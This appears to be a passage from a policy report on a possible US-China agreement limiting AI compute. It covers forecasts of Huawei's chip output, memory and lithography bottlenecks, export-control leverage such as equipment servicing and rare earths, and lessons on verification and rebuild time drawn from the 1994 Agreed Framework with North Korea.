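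Morgan Stanley forecasts that domestic suppliers will meet 86 percent of China's demand for AI chips by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. Foreign suppliers would meet the remaining 14 percent, and cutting off those chips might still hurt China if they were mainly for frontier training.

### How Huawei can lead in China and make so little

Feith also cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, or about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million expected from the United States. This is consistent with Chinese suppliers holding more than half of their domestic market, because that share is measured against all chips sold in China, while Huawei's percentage is measured against everything American companies make for the world.

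Huawei leads the Chinese market, but US controls and Beijing's own buying rules have kept that market small. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent in performance to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so its total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei's output were half of all the computing power sold in China, the whole Chinese market would equal less than 8 percent of Nvidia's output.

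The gap between 4 percent and the Institute for Progress's 1 to 2 percent comes partly from the choice of comparison and the forecast's date, October 2025. Imported parts also matter greatly. Epoch AI groups the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor that supplies it with data very quickly.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
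|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM, and half use none. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI thinks its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That figure is more useful to a negotiator because it is closer to what Huawei could still produce after a complete cutoff.

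### What sets the pace of Chinese production

The output of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is limited by how many silicon wafers it can process and by its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Outsiders have little reliable information about SMIC's yield, and CSIS expects China to keep yields secret. Huawei's designs provide some indirect evidence. The 910C has two processors of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 has two of about 400, probably because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimeters worked, the same density of defects would leave about 35 percent of the 950's processors working and 18 percent of the 910C's. These are not measured yields, but they illustrate what Huawei gained by making its processors smaller.

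Wafer capacity looks like less of a problem for Huawei than it did. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. According to a later Tom's Hardware article, SMIC's yields and the controls on memory were still holding Huawei back. Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit in 2026.

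Chinese companies built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, the supply has to come mainly from CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028.

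CXMT may be behind schedule. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, while Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Either a Chinese supplier is further along than it admits, or Huawei is getting the memory some other way, or Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM is too high. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about China's progress. It puts China one generation behind, with CXMT already shipping the equivalent of the HBM3E that South Korea's SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024 and planning the next generation for 2027. Downing's report makes that hard to believe for 2026, though China could still get there a year or two later.

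Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, is a longer-lasting limit. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and China cannot buy them. SMIC prints fine patterns with older machines by exposing the silicon several times, which is slow and wasteful. CSIS cited reports that Huawei was testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine and aiming for volume manufacturing by 2027. Epoch AI later doubted that China would have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. It expects SMIC's best process to keep fitting about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's.

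Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of circuits. It already does this in a phone chip, but it doesn't plan a stacked AI chip until 2030. The same density of defects that ruins a few phone chips would ruin nearly every stack of two large AI processors, so Huawei's success with phones is weak evidence of when it can make stacked AI chips.

### Enough to match the leading state

Parity is much further off. Epoch AI worked out an optimistic case in which China expands its HBM production eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia may make in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

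The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar result in December 2025. On assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei, the company's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly. According to a summary by TrendForce, Huawei plans no chip better than the H200 until late 2027, and buyers will probably wait until 2028 for large numbers. Epoch AI's figures give Huawei's Ascend 950 only half the arithmetic speed of the older H100, though some analysts already consider it roughly comparable to the H200.

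However, national totals may be the wrong comparison for an agreement about frontier AI. CSIS argues that China needs enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to keep up, and can have that while its national total is far behind. Epoch AI separately estimates that at the end of 2025 the world had AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of it, or roughly 2 to 3 million. China could gather that much for a single national project long before its total matched that of the United States, but the project would have to keep growing as the leading American companies grow. CSIS expects improvised Chinese clusters to fall behind once a single model needs millions of processors, though Anthropic's disclosure makes that forecast less certain.

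### Whether export controls delay or hasten the date

Huang argues that controls gave the Chinese market to Nvidia's rivals. Nvidia had about 95 percent of that market before the controls, and Huang now describes Nvidia's Chinese competitors as giants. Companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips buy from Huawei, which expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks controls have slowed Huawei overall, but says they could also help Huawei improve its software. Chinese laboratories with no alternative find faults that Huawei then fixes, which makes the chips easier for the next laboratory to use.

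Feith replies that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls to provoke it, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the chip controls. In Feith's view, controls deny Chinese chipmakers time, tools and know-how, and relaxing them would help the industry they are meant to hold back. The examples show that Beijing pursues self-reliance even without such controls, but they cannot show how much the controls added to its effort in chips, because nobody can observe how the Chinese chip industry would have developed without them.

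Bresnick's argument depends less on the past. Beijing knows that Washington could cut off its chip supply at any time, so it will keep subsidizing its chipmakers whether or not the current president allows sales. Stricter controls would therefore add little to China's existing drive to make its own chips, though Bresnick still calls them only a "delaying tactic". Beijing's response to the H200 supports this argument. It kept steering Chinese companies toward domestic chips after Washington agreed to allow sales.

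Much of the disagreement disappears when controls on finished chips are considered separately from controls on the means of making them. Refusing to sell chips to China gives Huawei more customers, but refusing to sell machines and memory limits how many chips it can make. In 2026 Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so additional customers bring it money and experience but few extra chips, and its output grows only as fast as the limits on supply allow. The controls as a whole are probably delaying parity, even if the ban on finished chips has helped domestic chips take over the Chinese market sooner.

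This affects what Washington can offer in a deal. Offering chipmaking machines in exchange for restraint would help China reach the point where it no longer needs the deal sooner. Selling finished chips would take sales away from Huawei and might delay that point, but only if Beijing let Chinese companies buy them. Beijing might well refuse because it is wary of another cutoff.

### Planning with a range of dates

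Forecasts of Chinese chip production have been both too low and too high. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, which was twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make that many, though with many foreign parts. Volume manufacturing with Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines has slipped from a reported target of 2027 to some time after 2030. A drafter who had relied on a single forecast would have been badly wrong about either Huawei's output or the machines.

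The evidence supports ranges roughly like these:

| Purpose | Early date | Late date | What would narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^26 FLOP | already passed | a few years away, if software problems persist | more large models trained entirely on Chinese chips |
| Ordinary home demand | about 2028 | after 2030 | volume production of Chinese HBM; Chinese companies renting less compute abroad |
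| Parity with the leading state | early 2030s | no date in sight | domestic lithography machines; stacked AI chips that work at scale |

The early date for meeting domestic demand assumes that CXMT meets its targets and that Chinese companies' needs do not grow much faster than expected. Reaching parity by the early date would require several breakthroughs at once.

Each government should plan around a different end of the range. Washington should have another means of enforcement working by the early date, since a cutoff might stop hurting then. Beijing might still need foreign supply until the late date, so any guarantee of access should last that long. For home demand, this means replacing the threat of a cutoff by about 2028 while guaranteeing supply into the 2030s. The overlap has drawbacks for both sides. Washington, for example, would pay for inspections it may not need yet and keep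 supplying a country that may no longer depend on it. But if each side planned on the date that suited it, there could be years in which neither the threat nor the guarantee was of any use.

Washington also cannot wait until it knows China has crossed a threshold. CSIS suggests the United States might discover a major Chinese advance one to two years late, and the monitoring equipment in Plan A would take another year or two to prepare. If work on replacing chip leverage began only after proof of China's self-sufficiency, an agreement could therefore go two to four years with no working enforcement.

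China will know more about its own factories than the United States does, and it may have reason to hide progress as well as setbacks. If it privately expects to meet domestic demand in 2028 while the United States expects 2032, it can accept obligations for the intervening four years that it does not intend to keep. A drafter can guard against this by checking whether China would have reason to stay in the agreement under both the earliest and latest estimates. The draft fails this test if China's participation depends on it still needing American chips in 2032, however likely that seems.

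## Finding the dependencies that outlast domestic chip production

A state that makes all its own AI chips may still need foreign chipmaking machines, foreign parts to keep them running and foreign customers to help pay for them. Some of these dependencies could give China a reason to keep a compute agreement even after a chip cutoff no longer hurts it. Others would provide little leverage because the supplier has already stopped selling or Chinese factories hold years of stock.

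### Turning a list of imports into an estimate of leverage

The first step is to divide each import into the parts and services that someone could withhold separately. The laser in a lithography machine, for example, wears out, and its replacement may come from a different company than the machine. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), a proposed US law on chipmaking equipment, lists lasers, optics and power generators among the components that officials should assess.

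Next, the drafter should set aside anything the supplier already refuses to sell. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are the main example, because the United States and the Netherlands have kept them out of China since 2019.

For everything else, there are four questions. Who can deny it? How soon would a denial reduce output? How soon would a substitute arrive? Would the governments in control really act? The answers combine into a rough estimate:

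expected loss = yearly loss × (years until a substitute − years until output falls) × chance that suppliers act

Suppose a chip industry would lose $40 billion a year without foreign servicing. If suppliers withdrew servicing, output would start to fall after one year and a substitute would arrive after three, so the industry would lose $80 billion over two years. With an even chance that the suppliers would withdraw servicing, the expected loss is $40 billion. If the factories had three years of spare parts, the expected loss would be zero.

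### Machines, parts and service engineers

China has been the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment for four years in a row, despite US and allied controls. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a report by the US House Select Committee on China, reports that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from large foreign suppliers. These included ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among the suppliers' top customers between 2022 and 2024.

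The committee found that China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. It blames the rise on controls that apply only to certain Chinese chipmakers, leaving suppliers free to ship the same tools to others. It also cites figures showing that Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment used in China grew from 25 to 35 percent in 2025.

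These purchases have weakened the threat of a ban on new machines. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told the same committee that SMIC is testing China's first immersion DUV machine, which prints finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. If Chinese machines are widely used within three years, a ban on new sales might never reduce CXMT's and YMTC's output.

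Servicing is a better point of control because the stockpiled machines need it too. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate tools and replace parts. The United States bars its own toolmakers from doing this at advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still allow it.

Estimates of what would happen if servicing and parts supply stopped are poorly supported. IO+ expects yields at the factories to fall within 12 to 18 months but gives no source. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the tools would stop working within a year, but doubts this. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and were hired locally, so they could work for the factories instead. Parts would be harder to replace, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply lasers for ASML machines.

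The congressional committee's own evidence supports these doubts. The committee cites a report that Chinese factories upgraded older ASML machines using secondhand components and outside engineers, well enough to keep making advanced phone and AI chips. A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce output without stopping it. Washington might also struggle to measure the effect, since its inspectors need Chinese permission to visit a factory and can wait months to get it. Chinese security staff then escort them during the visit.

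### Memory, software, materials, cloud services and customers

High-bandwidth memory shows how quickly a dependency can shrink. The House Select Committee on China cites an estimate that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much of this memory as China did in 2025, and a projection that they will make 70 times as much in 2026. The ratio falls so sharply mostly because China started near zero. US controls already cover this memory, so the remaining leverage comes mainly from stopping smuggling.

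Chinese chip designers rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Losing it would slow development of the next generation of chips, but factories could keep making the current one. Cutting off access is also hard to enforce. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over exports that reached a Chinese military university through front organizations.

Cutting off specialty materials might work faster. Japanese companies lead in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Photoresist has a limited shelf life, so a cutoff could reduce output within months, but a drafter would need to know how much China has in storage before relying on that.

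Foreign cloud services are different because the chips stay outside China. The committee cites a report that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through another company. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud providers could in principle withdraw access in real time, but warn that customers might respond by turning to non-US providers, buying their own hardware or smuggling it. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), reported that Washington's November rule would require licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

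Foreign customers give the weakest leverage for now. Qualcomm, Dell and HP have approved CXMT as a supplier during the current memory shortage. If CXMT comes to depend on them, losing them would cut the revenue that pays for its expansion, though Beijing could make up the difference with subsidies. A boycott would also hurt the buyers while the shortage lasts.

### Whether the allies would act

As of early December 2026, the United States had not substantively changed its equipment controls in two years. Congress is considering a change through the MATCH Act. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes a ban on selling or servicing "chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China, meaning tools that China cannot make itself. All facilities run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC would lose access to foreign equipment and technical support.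 Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar controls before the United States applied its own controls to their companies, on the grounds that those companies' machines depend on American technology.

Negotiations have changed the bill's terms. Lawmakers dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Baumgartner's June text gives allies 240 days, extendable by 60, requires licenses for servicing and expires after five years. On 5 December, 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress was trying to attach the bill to the annual defense act and pass it before the holiday recess.

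If the bill became law at the end of December, the allies' deadline would fall between late May and late August 2027. If yields then took 12 to 18 months to fall, the first real effect would come between mid-2028 and early 2029. By then China may be able to meet its own ordinary demand for chips, but a servicing cutoff could still hurt because it would disrupt the factories that meet that demand.

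Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in Chinese state media. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objection at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)). Germany also has an industrial interest, since the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

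In 1982, according to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration gave up within months. ChinaTalk expects less trouble this time because the bill threatens particular companies' sales, whereas European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security.

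The allies mainly object to being forced. The Netherlands cooperated on EUV machines in 2019 and restricted some DUV machines in 2023, and it still favors case-by-case licensing. It might therefore agree in advance to stop servicing if inspectors found that China had broken a compute agreement. This would be easier to accept than a permanent ban because ASML could keep its Chinese business as long as China complied. ASML's finance chief has estimated that a full servicing ban would reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Based on 2025 sales, that is €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year, which Washington could offer to cover. China could still punish ASML under its Blocking Rules, which expose companies to legal risk for complying with foreign restrictions.

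| Dependency | Who can deny it | Time until output falls | Time until a substitute | Would they act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Netherlands, US | no further effect, since China has none | probably after 2030 | already do |
| New DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan; US through its technology | up to 3 years for stockpilers | Chinese machine in testing | case by case; Dutch oppose a blanket ban |
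| Etching and deposition tools | US, Japan | slow, since installed tools keep working | Chinese tools near the required standard, but too few | US partly; Japan uncertain |
| Lithography parts and servicing | Netherlands, Japan; US through its technology | perhaps 12–18 months | engineers at once; some parts much later | doubtful unless agreed in advance |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, US | soon, as stockpiles run out | about 2026–2028 | controls exist, but smuggling continues |
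| Design software | US, Germany | next generation of chips | partial alternatives now | US already restricts some users |
| Photoresist | mainly Japan | possibly months | unknown | untested |
| Foreign cloud services | US, host countries | access could end at once | depends on spare chips elsewhere | US is tightening; hosts uncertain |
| Foreign customers | buyers' governments | only through lost revenue | subsidies or home sales | unlikely during the memory shortage |

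### Why most of these levers are too slow for a breakout

A breakout is a move beyond the agreed limits, meant to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. A state can attempt one with chips that are already running. At the speed assumed in the estimates of Chinese production, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If a servicing cutoff takes a year to reduce yields, the state could complete twelve such runs in sequence before its factories lost any output.

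The cutoff would have more effect in a long race, though less than its supporters might expect. Suppose a state has a million chips, makes another million each year and loses foreign servicing on the day it breaks the agreement. If its output halves after one year, it will have 2.5 million chips at the end of the second year instead of 3 million. That difference could matter to a government that needs years of growing compute to stay competitive, but it would hardly worry one that expects a single training run to decide the contest.

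Withdrawing cloud access takes effect immediately, but a government planning a breakout would be foolish to run it in a foreign data center. The threat still has some value as a punishment, because the country's companies would lose the foreign computing power they use for other work.

### Why a lever works best before anyone uses it

While a factory can buy ASML parts, it has little reason to risk production on untested Chinese ones. After a cutoff it has no choice, and its engineers find and fix the faults. Once the Chinese parts work, the factory doesn't have to switch back, even if ASML can sell to it again. Chan argues that earlier US controls pushed Beijing to seek self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain. How much they added to China's existing drive is disputed, but it is easier to predict that a cutoff will make factories more willing to try Chinese parts.

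A credible warning can have some of the same effect, because it gives customers time to stockpile. Baumgartner's text addresses this by requiring officials who extend the allies' deadline to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Tang and Tran argue more broadly that each new licensing or monitoring condition may shorten the period in which China depends on American suppliers.

Continuing to sell also carries a risk. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an earlier report by the House Select Committee on China, warned that China was building an industry that could withstand later restrictions. A drafter can reduce this risk by limiting sales of new machines while still supplying lasers and replacement parts. That would preserve more leverage for an agreement, because a new machine adds capacity for many years, while lasers and parts keep existing capacity going and have to be bought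 again.

The MATCH Act would restrict both without getting a promise on compute in return. It would also leave a president less to offer, because equipment controls written into law are harder to trade away. Licensing might leave some room for a deal, depending on the final wording.

### Rare earths and mutual dependence

China has a comparable lever in rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many weapons. It introduced controls on some of them in April 2025 and expanded them that October, then paused the new measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). Beijing can impose these controls without persuading any allies to join. How soon they would hurt the United States depends on American stocks, and how long the harm would last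 depends on how quickly other countries can build mines and refineries. Imposing the controls gives those countries a reason to build faster, just as an equipment cutoff does for China.

The trade truce is the best available evidence on whether such mutual threats can support an agreement. Washington has suspended, also until 10 January, a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026). Both governments extended their suspensions in November after a video call between their trade negotiators (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). If the pause lasts until January, it will have held for about fourteen months.

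Both sides kept taking smaller steps during that time. China barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten US entities in June (Hsiao (2026), in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*). The United States tightened its rules on rented computing power in November. Neither step was serious enough to end the truce. A compute agreement that relied on the same threats would have a similar weakness, because each side could exceed the limits a little at a time without making a full cutoff worthwhile for the other.

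Mutual dependence could still help with Beijing's fear of an arbitrary cutoff. If China would respond to a halt in lithography parts by withholding rare earths from the United States, Washington would have a reason to stop the parts only over a serious breach. This works only if both dependencies last about equally long. If American manufacturers found other sources of rare earths by 2030 while Chinese factories still needed ASML parts, Beijing would lose its protection.

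The two governments would also need to keep these goods out of other disputes. Threats to withhold them now support a truce covering tariffs, port fees and company blacklists, so a quarrel over any of those could use up the leverage meant for compute. A draft agreement could name the parts and metals and allow either side to stop supplying them only after a finding that the other had broken the compute limits. The Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

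## Settling irreversible terms before the rival is self-sufficient

While Washington still has leverage over China's chip supply, it can try to obtain concessions that China could not quickly reverse. This approach, called front-loading, places the rising power's concessions early in an agreement, while it still has reason to make them. These concessions help only if they still constrain China once it can make enough chips for itself.

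### Rebuild time as the measure of a concession

China could withdraw a pledge to stay under a compute cap almost immediately, and a promise to leave slowly is hardly more secure. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. But Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, and a state leaving to build a forbidden model would have every reason to ignore them.

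A better measure of a concession is its rebuild time: how long the state would need, without the other side's help, to recover what it gave up. The other side has to notice the rebuilding and respond before it ends, so what matters is

time to spare = rebuild time − time to notice − time to respond

Suppose China dismantles a production line that would take 24 months to rebuild, and the United States needs six months to respond once it notices the rebuilding. If it notices after 12 months, it has six months to spare. If it notices after 20, its response comes two months too late. That could easily happen, since CSIS estimates that the United States might discover a major Chinese advance one to two years late. Inspectors who detect rebuilding sooner can add as much protection as a more drastic dismantling would.

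Most of what inspectors provide is information, which China cannot take back but which goes out of date. If China expelled them, Washington would still know where the data centers were and how many chips they had held. But at Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 1.5 million chips, another 100,000 uncounted chips would leave the factories about every 24 days. Cheating in secret would usually take much longer than breaking the agreement openly:

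| Concession | Time to undo it openly | Time to get around it secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to stay under a cap | none | none, if nobody monitors the chips |
| Verified count of chips | the count stays known but goes out of date | months or years of diverting a few chips at a time |
| Chips gathered in known sites | weeks or months to move them, in view of satellites | very long for large numbers |
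| Monitoring equipment | hours to disconnect it, which raises an alarm | depends on how well it resists tampering |
| Inspectors in chip factories | days to expel them | long enough to build a hidden production line or falsify records |
| Removal of chipmaking machines | probably years | years, plus the difficulty of hiding a factory |

These times are rough estimates. Verification cannot stop China from openly breaking the limits with chips already in place. It does force China to either break them in full view or slowly assemble covert compute, meaning undeclared chips that inspectors do not monitor.

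### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea's nuclear program is a good test of rebuild time because outsiders later learned how quickly each part of it came back. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down a small reactor that produced plutonium, a plant that separated the plutonium from used fuel, and a fuel factory. It also stopped building two much larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material, by 2003. Atomic Archive's text of the *Agreed Framework* also provides for fuel oil to replace the lost energy, starting within three months and rising to 500,000 tons a year.

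The freeze took about a month to put in place. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used seals and cameras, and could enter some areas at 20 to 60 minutes' notice. The IAEA was confident that all five sites had stopped work, according to *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

North Korea's permanent concessions came much later in the schedule. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that North Korea could put off dismantling its plants, giving up the used fuel and settling the dispute over suspected waste sites for at least five years. It did not have to admit inspectors everywhere until a significant part of the light-water project was complete. The inspectors would then need three or four years to find out how much plutonium North Korea already had, so every delay in construction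 delayed that finding. Meanwhile, the evidence was deteriorating. The IAEA had warned since 1995 that the chance to check North Korea's original declaration "might be lost", but North Korea called the agency's requests premature, and the agreed timetable gave it grounds for saying so.

Neither side met all its commitments. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), bought most of the oil and was often short of money. Shipments were irregular for the first three years, as Jones (1999) told Congress in *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework*. A U.S. Senate subcommittee heard in 1998 that KEDO was $47 million in debt and that North Korea had responded by starting maintenance at its plutonium plant. NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site* dates the first concrete for the reactors to August 2002, only a year before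 the original deadline. The first reactor could not have run before 2008.

Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The CIA judged that the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating and might eventually supply two or more weapons a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. US officials confronted North Korea in October 2002, and KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. KEDO also slowed work on the reactors to apply pressure, which a Brookings (2006) paper calls an "invisible slowdown".

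North Korea expelled the inspectors on 31 December and restarted the small reactor in January. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea also left the Nonproliferation Treaty on one day's notice instead of the required three months. North Korea argued that the notice it had given and then suspended in 1993 still counted.

| Part of the program | During the freeze | After the agreement collapsed |
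|---|---|---|
| Small reactor (5 megawatts) | shut down, with regular maintenance | running again within weeks |
| Used fuel | in storage in North Korea | a source of weapons plutonium in 2003 |
| 50-megawatt reactor, about a year from completion | no maintenance | never finished; under demolition by 2010 |
| 200-megawatt reactor | no maintenance | abandoned |

Maintenance explains much of the difference, as Braun, Hecker and colleagues (2016) show in *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework*. Engineers serviced the small reactor throughout the freeze. North Korea also told the IAEA that it had to run its plutonium-separation equipment regularly in case the agreement collapsed, and it did so every month while inspectors watched. Nobody maintained the larger reactors, which deteriorated until they were not worth saving.

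The agreement left a serious gap by not requiring North Korea to ship out its used fuel early. American technicians spent years sealing the corroding rods in cans and then left them in the country. Hecker reports that plutonium from that fuel went into North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Early removal would have deprived North Korea of material for several weapons.

Even so, the freeze prevented a great deal of plutonium production. The small reactor could make about one weapon's worth of plutonium a year, and the 50-megawatt reactor about ten. If the larger one had started up in 1996, it could have produced enough for some 70 weapons by the end of 2002. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, thought that North Korea might have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003 without the agreement. The Nautilus Institute estimated that all the plants, including the unfinished ones,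 could have supported more than 50 weapons a year. These figures assume that North Korea could have completed the reactors and run them well, which is uncertain. But the ruin of the two large reactors was a gain that outlasted the agreement.

Washington's response to the uranium program put the agreement's other gains at risk. The enrichment plant was years from producing anything, but ending the freeze gave North Korea access to fuel for several weapons within months. John Bolton, an official who opposed the agreement, later called the intelligence about the uranium program "the hammer I had been looking for". A compute agreement would have the same weakness if the only response to one hidden data center were to stop all chip sales. China would then have little reason to let inspectors stay at its other sites.

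A second agreement, in 2007, used smaller steps, trading oil for measures that disabled the plants. When the other governments fell behind, North Korea slowed the unloading of its reactor to 30 fuel rods a day, so that a full load of 8,000 would take about nine months. The other governments likewise seemed to be matching their oil deliveries to North Korea's progress, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Nobody risked much at any one step, but the talks stalled over verification in December 2008, weeks before a new US president took office.

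North Korea had blown up the reactor's cooling tower by the time it expelled the inspectors again in 2009. It did not restart the reactor until 2013, possibly because it lacked another way to cool it. If so, the demolition delayed the restart by about four years, compared with only a few weeks after the earlier eight years of careful shutdown.

### Losses that a later agreement could not repair

Waiting can also make some things impossible to recover. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett, a MIRI researcher who helped write its draft treaty, rates each loss by how hard it would be to reverse:

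| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | ways to defeat chip monitoring; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |
| Difficult to reverse | losing track of existing chips or of new production; training spread across many small clusters |
| Almost impossible to reverse | better algorithms; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |

The ratings are judgments, but they help a drafter decide what to settle first. Finding existing chips is urgent. Barnett thinks governments could still recover chips from hidden facilities with enough political will, but that widespread dispersal might be effectively permanent. Searching at the start also has an advantage because inspectors need to look for old chips only once if every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out. The paper cites Epoch AI data that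 trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company. Another 1.12 million are in Chinese hands without a named owner, enough for eleven clusters of 100,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends gathering chips into fewer sites as soon as possible, because fewer countries and data center operators need to take part now than later.

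A promise to delete a dangerous model would be a poor early concession. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive, and nobody yet knows how to prove that no copies remain. Anyone who kept a copy could restore the model as quickly as they could load it, so an agreement has to prevent the training run. An agreement also can't reverse advances in algorithms. The threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability is only the lowest estimate that Barnett cites. The highest is sixtyfold, which would make a long negotiation very damaging.

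Barnett advises governments to act early because nobody can tell in advance how many untracked chips would be too many. This argument is sound for easy steps, such as recording who owns which chips, but weaker for demanding ones, because it would apply equally well at any date and however demanding the step.

### An exchange of chips for verification

Washington already trades access to chips for money, and it could ask for inspections instead. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) observed that this turned export controls into something to bargain with. In December Trump offered more powerful chips for 25 percent, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

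*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would start with a registry of advanced chips, then add custody tracking and later monitoring devices on the chips themselves. Countries that stayed out would have restricted access to the best chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods that governments could have in place in about a year to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Those methods are for American exports, so counting Huawei's chips would need separate Chinese consent.

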